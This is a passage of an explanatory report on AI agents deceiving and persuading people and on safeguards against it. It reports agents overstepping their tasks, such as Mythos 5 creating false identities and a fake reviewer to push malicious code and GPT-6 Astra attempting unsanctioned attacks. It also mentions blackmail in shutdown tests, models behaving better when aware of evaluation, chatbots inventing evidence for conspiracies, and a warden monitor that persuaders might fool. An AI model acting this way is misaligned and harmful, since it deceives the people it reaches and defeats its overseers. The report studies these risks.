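Replays of the July incident have the same difficulty. Constantin reports that newer models began the attack far less often than Mythos 5 did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' greater awareness of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, the improvement could disappear when an agent deals with real people.

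Newer models have not always behaved better. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026, AISI tested it in security exercises where another language model simulated the outside world, so no real person could be involved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and that it too created fake identities.

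### Who did what the agents wanted

The next table sets these cases beside the TaskRabbit job of 2023, in which GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight.

| Case | Who set the goal | Deception | Did anyone do what the agent wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit, 2023 | Testers | A false excuse | Yes, a worker solved the puzzle |
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Researchers, who also invented the threat of shutdown | Mainly a threat | No real person was involved |
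| Kai Gritun, February 2026 | Unknown | It hid that it was an AI | Yes, several projects accepted its code |
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | Unclear; who chose the attack is in dispute | Little, so far as anyone has shown | No |
| AISI exercise, July 2026 | AISI set the task, and the agent chose to involve outsiders | False names, a fake reviewer and false denials | No, the maintainer refused |

None of these cases clearly involves an agent with an ambition of its own. In the two tests by AISI and OpenAI's partners, people set a task and the agent chose a dishonest way to complete it. An agent can harm someone this way without wanting power or survival. The blackmail tests come closest to self-preservation, but the researchers created both the danger to the agent and the means to avert it.

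The people who complied had ordinary reasons. The TaskRabbit worker was doing a small paid job, and the maintainers who accepted Kai Gritun's changes got code that met their standards. Pressure worked less well in these few cases. Shambaugh responded to the attack by publicising it. Mythos 5 needed someone to approve its code change without looking closely, but it drew more attention to the change by arguing with the warning about it.

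## Trials of safeguards and the rules in force

A bystander's public warning helped stop Mythos 5 from getting its harmful code accepted. Most people who talk with an AI have no bystander to warn them and depend on safeguards that developers, platforms or governments set up beforehand. A safeguard should be judged by whether an AI influences people less when they have it. Researchers have tested some safeguards this way, and the one that lawmakers rely on most did badly.

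### Telling the model to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

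| Model | Arguing for the theory: rise in belief (points) | Arguing against it: fall in belief (points) | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
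| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 (belief fell) | Not given | 3.6% |

On average, GPT-4o was about as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it, and its standard safeguards made no clear difference. Arguing against a theory had an advantage only in the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger.

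Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief it caused when promoting a theory by almost two-thirds, and left its ability to weaken belief roughly intact. It failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief about 64% as much as the standard model did. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model did not comply, but these figures suggest that weaker arguments in the other conversations contributed at least as much.

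The groups compared came from separate experiments rather than being randomly assigned within one, and people in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. Accurate claims can also mislead. Belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations, where a fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find little to correct.

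An instruction to be accurate protects people only if the chatbot's operator adds it, and an operator who wants to mislead people won't. GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build similar behaviour into the model. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, although the researchers had told it to and had allowed it to lie. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. The other three recent models tried to promote it in 88% to 97%. But someone may be able to remove GPT-5.2's safeguard by retraining the model, as the research group FAR.AI did with GPT-4o's safeguards.

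Correcting people afterwards worked very well. People who had talked with the misleading AI learned that it might have lied, then talked with a second AI that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people whom the first AI had talked out of a theory had the same kind of follow-up. Their belief stayed down, so the second AI wasn't just reversing the first one's effect.

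However, the correction came within minutes, and the second AI was given the whole conversation and the first AI's secret instructions. Outside a study, people would first have to realise that an AI had misled them. It is also unclear how long the correction lasts.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. The largest increase from any model that argued for a theory was 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. If people behave the same way with real posts, a false belief that an AI creates in one person may spread less than a true one.

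### Labels and warnings

Labels that identify a message as AI-written have not reduced its effect in recent trials. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI had written it, some saw one saying a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of less than two points.

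Labels on chatbots did not reduce persuasion either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. The label added almost no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking with an AI.

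AI labels can lower people's opinion of a text without making it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier work, describes experiments in which people judged the same arguments to be less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made people in Britain think a text was less accurate but had no clear effect on their support for the policy it described.

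Labels on pictures are more useful. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that in two experiments they reduced belief in what an AI-made image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The difference makes sense, because a photograph is evidence that something happened and a synthetic image isn't, while an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it. But image labels can mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which labels made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled AI pictures.

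Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do limits its influence more than only telling them what it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Opinions moved by only 6.3 points. People in this group also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, so disclosure would hurt even an honest campaign's reputation.

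A general warning can reduce a chatbot's influence even if it doesn't reveal the chatbot's aim. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people that someone can instruct a model to persuade and that it may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in political views by 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. The reductions were small, at 1.8 points in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second, because the chatbots had not changed people's views much even without a warning. The warning did not clearly lower people's trust in AI generally.

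A warning can also change how people see a chatbot without much changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less. The banner did not clearly make them less sure they were right or more willing to make amends, though the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

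Salvi and colleagues found that "Sponsored" labels also did not clearly reduce the influence of the chatbot that recommended e-books. Even with the labels and a warning, only about 35% of the books that people named as promoted were actually promoted, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. A warning may help most when it gives people a reason to defend a view they already hold. People have no reason to argue with a chatbot that flatters them, and they have little to defend when choosing among unfamiliar books. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that disclosure worked better on people who had initially opposed the policy, which counts against this explanation.

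Warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them. A covert campaign won't disclose its instructions, but a platform could still show a general warning.

Training people to resist persuasion could protect them for longer than a warning, but most of the evidence comes from studies of persuasion by people. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) builds on work from 1961 by the psychologist William McGuire, who found that exposing people to weak versions of an argument helps them resist stronger ones later. In one field experiment, researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about manipulation techniques before other videos. The experiment does not show whether such training helps against a chatbot that can answer objections. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which a brief AI-literacy lesson did not stop people from relying on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

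### A second AI that watches the first

A second AI could also watch a chatbot conversation on the user's behalf. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which fund to invest in or whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal that went against the person's interests. For half of the participants, a second model, the "warden", read the conversation and could send them private advice but could not block anything.

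Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser, which matters because the people who most need protection may face an AI more capable than any they can use. The warden was least effective in a hiring decision, where the 19-point reduction could be due to chance.

The warden also raised false alarms, and honest advisers' success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, it sometimes flagged sound advice about average returns as manipulation. When most advice is honest, such false alarms might harm a user more than the occasional manipulation would. If 5% of advisers had a hidden goal, then out of 1,000 decisions the warden would prevent about 17 or 18 bad ones (50 × 0.35) and spoil about 82 good ones (950 × 0.086). It would therefore be worth using only where a bad decision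 does much more harm than a missed good one, as when an agent asks for a password.

The study used simulated decisions, and a persuader that expected a warden could also try to fool the warden. Costello and colleagues suggest that AI monitors may struggle with arguments that use true statements to mislead.

### Checks on identity and payment

Warnings and wardens make people harder to persuade. Identity checks, payment checks and limits on messages are meant to stop an AI from reaching people at all. The case for these checks and limits rests on argument and a few incidents, rather than on measurements showing that they reduce an AI's influence.

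Suppose an agent has to write to about 3,000 people to find one who agrees. If a platform lets each account write to 20 strangers a day, the agent needs 150 accounts to do this in a day, or one account for 150 days. If the platform also requires a different person's identity document for every account, the plan becomes slow and risky. If it instead charges $10 per account, the plan becomes only slightly more expensive, since 150 accounts would cost $1,500.

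Existing checks have had mixed results. CAPTCHAs stopped most agents in the AI Village in 2025, but a year later Mythos 5 opened accounts under invented names. State-linked groups have also used false identities to get jobs. Reddit moderators objected to the University of Zurich's AI accounts only after the trial had ended. These cases don't show how many attempts the checks prevent.

Payment checks identify whoever owns the card or bank account, so an agent using its owner's account passes. They can also exclude people looking for work. A lawyer who wrote a commentary on RentAHuman for JURIST tried to register as a worker from Iran and was told that jobs weren't available in his country.

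Limits on reach don't protect against an assistant that people already consult every day, or an agent whose job gives it access to an engineer. In those cases, protection has to come from the model's behaviour or from rules about what the engineer may do alone.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright, but its ban is narrow. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the conditions in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must apply:

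- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
- It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The result causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose an agent falsely tells Marta that the parcel holds a sick neighbour's inhaler, and she carries it. The agent has deceived her into a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, but she has lost only half an hour, so the ban probably doesn't apply. It could apply if a similar lie persuaded her to hand over her savings. Freshfields, another law firm, says significant harm includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm.

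The ban applies even if nobody intended the deception. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, legislators widened the original proposal to cover unintended harm, and harm to groups as well as individuals. A company whose agent chooses dishonest methods on its own therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that it never told the agent to lie. The European Commission has published guidelines on how to read the ban, but the law firm Wiggin notes that they aren't binding.

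The ban's harm condition is hard to test in advance, since experiments can't ethically cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also treat the manipulative process as a harm, whatever its outcome, because they can observe a model's behaviour before release. But in their own results, how often the model used manipulative cues did not reliably predict how much it influenced people.

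For the most capable models, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code tells developers always to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that developers who sign the code must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. These developers must therefore assess manipulation before release, while the ban in Article 5 applies to systems on the market or in use.

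In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments added two prohibitions to Article 5 and that these took effect on 2 December. The amendments also delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems until 2027 or 2028 and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

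### Laws that make chatbots identify themselves

The Act's disclosure rule, Article 50, took effect on its original date of 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking with an AI. Since January 2026, California has required a similar notice for companion chatbots that a reasonable person might mistake for a human. It also requires regular reminders for minors.

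In the week before the European rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label based on the EU's own design and found that it did not reduce persuasion. Participants had already worked out that they were talking with a chatbot, so this result doesn't show that disclosure is useless when an AI passes for a person. The rule can also serve other purposes. People may want to know what they are talking to even if knowing doesn't change their opinions, and the debt-collection and loan-renewal studies suggest that people treat a voice on the phone differently when they know it is a machine.

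Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's law on political advertising, which requires adverts to name their sponsor and explain any use of personal data to target people. That law doesn't cover chatbots. A similar rule for chatbots would need audits, because a campaign could misreport its chatbot's instructions.

### How companies treat the risk

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets an exploratory threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so add to severe, large-scale harm. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must review the remaining risk and make a written case for safety before releasing it to the public. Possible safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring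 its use and verifying users.

Google DeepMind's framework gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders can't tell whether a 13-point shift in opinion would count. It also treats manipulation only as misuse by people, though a separate part covers models that might undermine human control. And it allows the company to consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and less protected, which could make a risky release easier to justify. The newsletter writer frontierrisk objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

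In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for. The revised framework reserves those categories for severe risks that are measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

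The two companies reason more alike than their categories suggest. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself. Trials of warnings give some support to this confidence in society's defences, but trials of plain AI labels don't.

A company's framework is also a poor guide to how its models behave. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Pro usually promoted conspiracy theories when told to, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually didn't, even though OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The experiment tested only one kind of request, and GPT-5.2 might comply with others.

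### Who employs the worker

None of these rules settles who is responsible when an agent hires someone. The agent can't be the employer, so JURIST's commentary names three other possible parties to the contract: the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, and the platform.

In most American states, an automated system can already form a contract on behalf of whoever uses it, even if no human reviewed the deal. A worker hired by a known company's AI agent can therefore pursue the company for payment. The worker has much less recourse if nobody can identify the agent's operator, as with the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. Checking the hirer's identity would help workers in that position, even if it did nothing to reduce persuasion.

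Whether the worker is an employee or an independent contractor is harder to settle. Courts have disagreed for years about Uber drivers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes and fares. An appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The commentary argues that an agent's detailed instructions strengthen the case for employment because they leave the worker little room for judgement. A courier who does one ten-minute errand for a stranger still looks more like a contractor.

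Criminal law raises a further problem, because guilt usually depends on what someone intended or knew. Suppose a user tells an agent to find out someone's daily routine, and the agent pays three strangers, none of whom knows the purpose, to note when the target leaves home, where they go and which car they drive. The user may be guilty of stalking if that was the aim. But if the user gave the agent a lawful goal and it devised the surveillance itself, a prosecutor might find nobody who had the required intent. A victim who sued for damages would have to show that someone should have foreseen what the agent would do, which may become easier as incidents accumulate.
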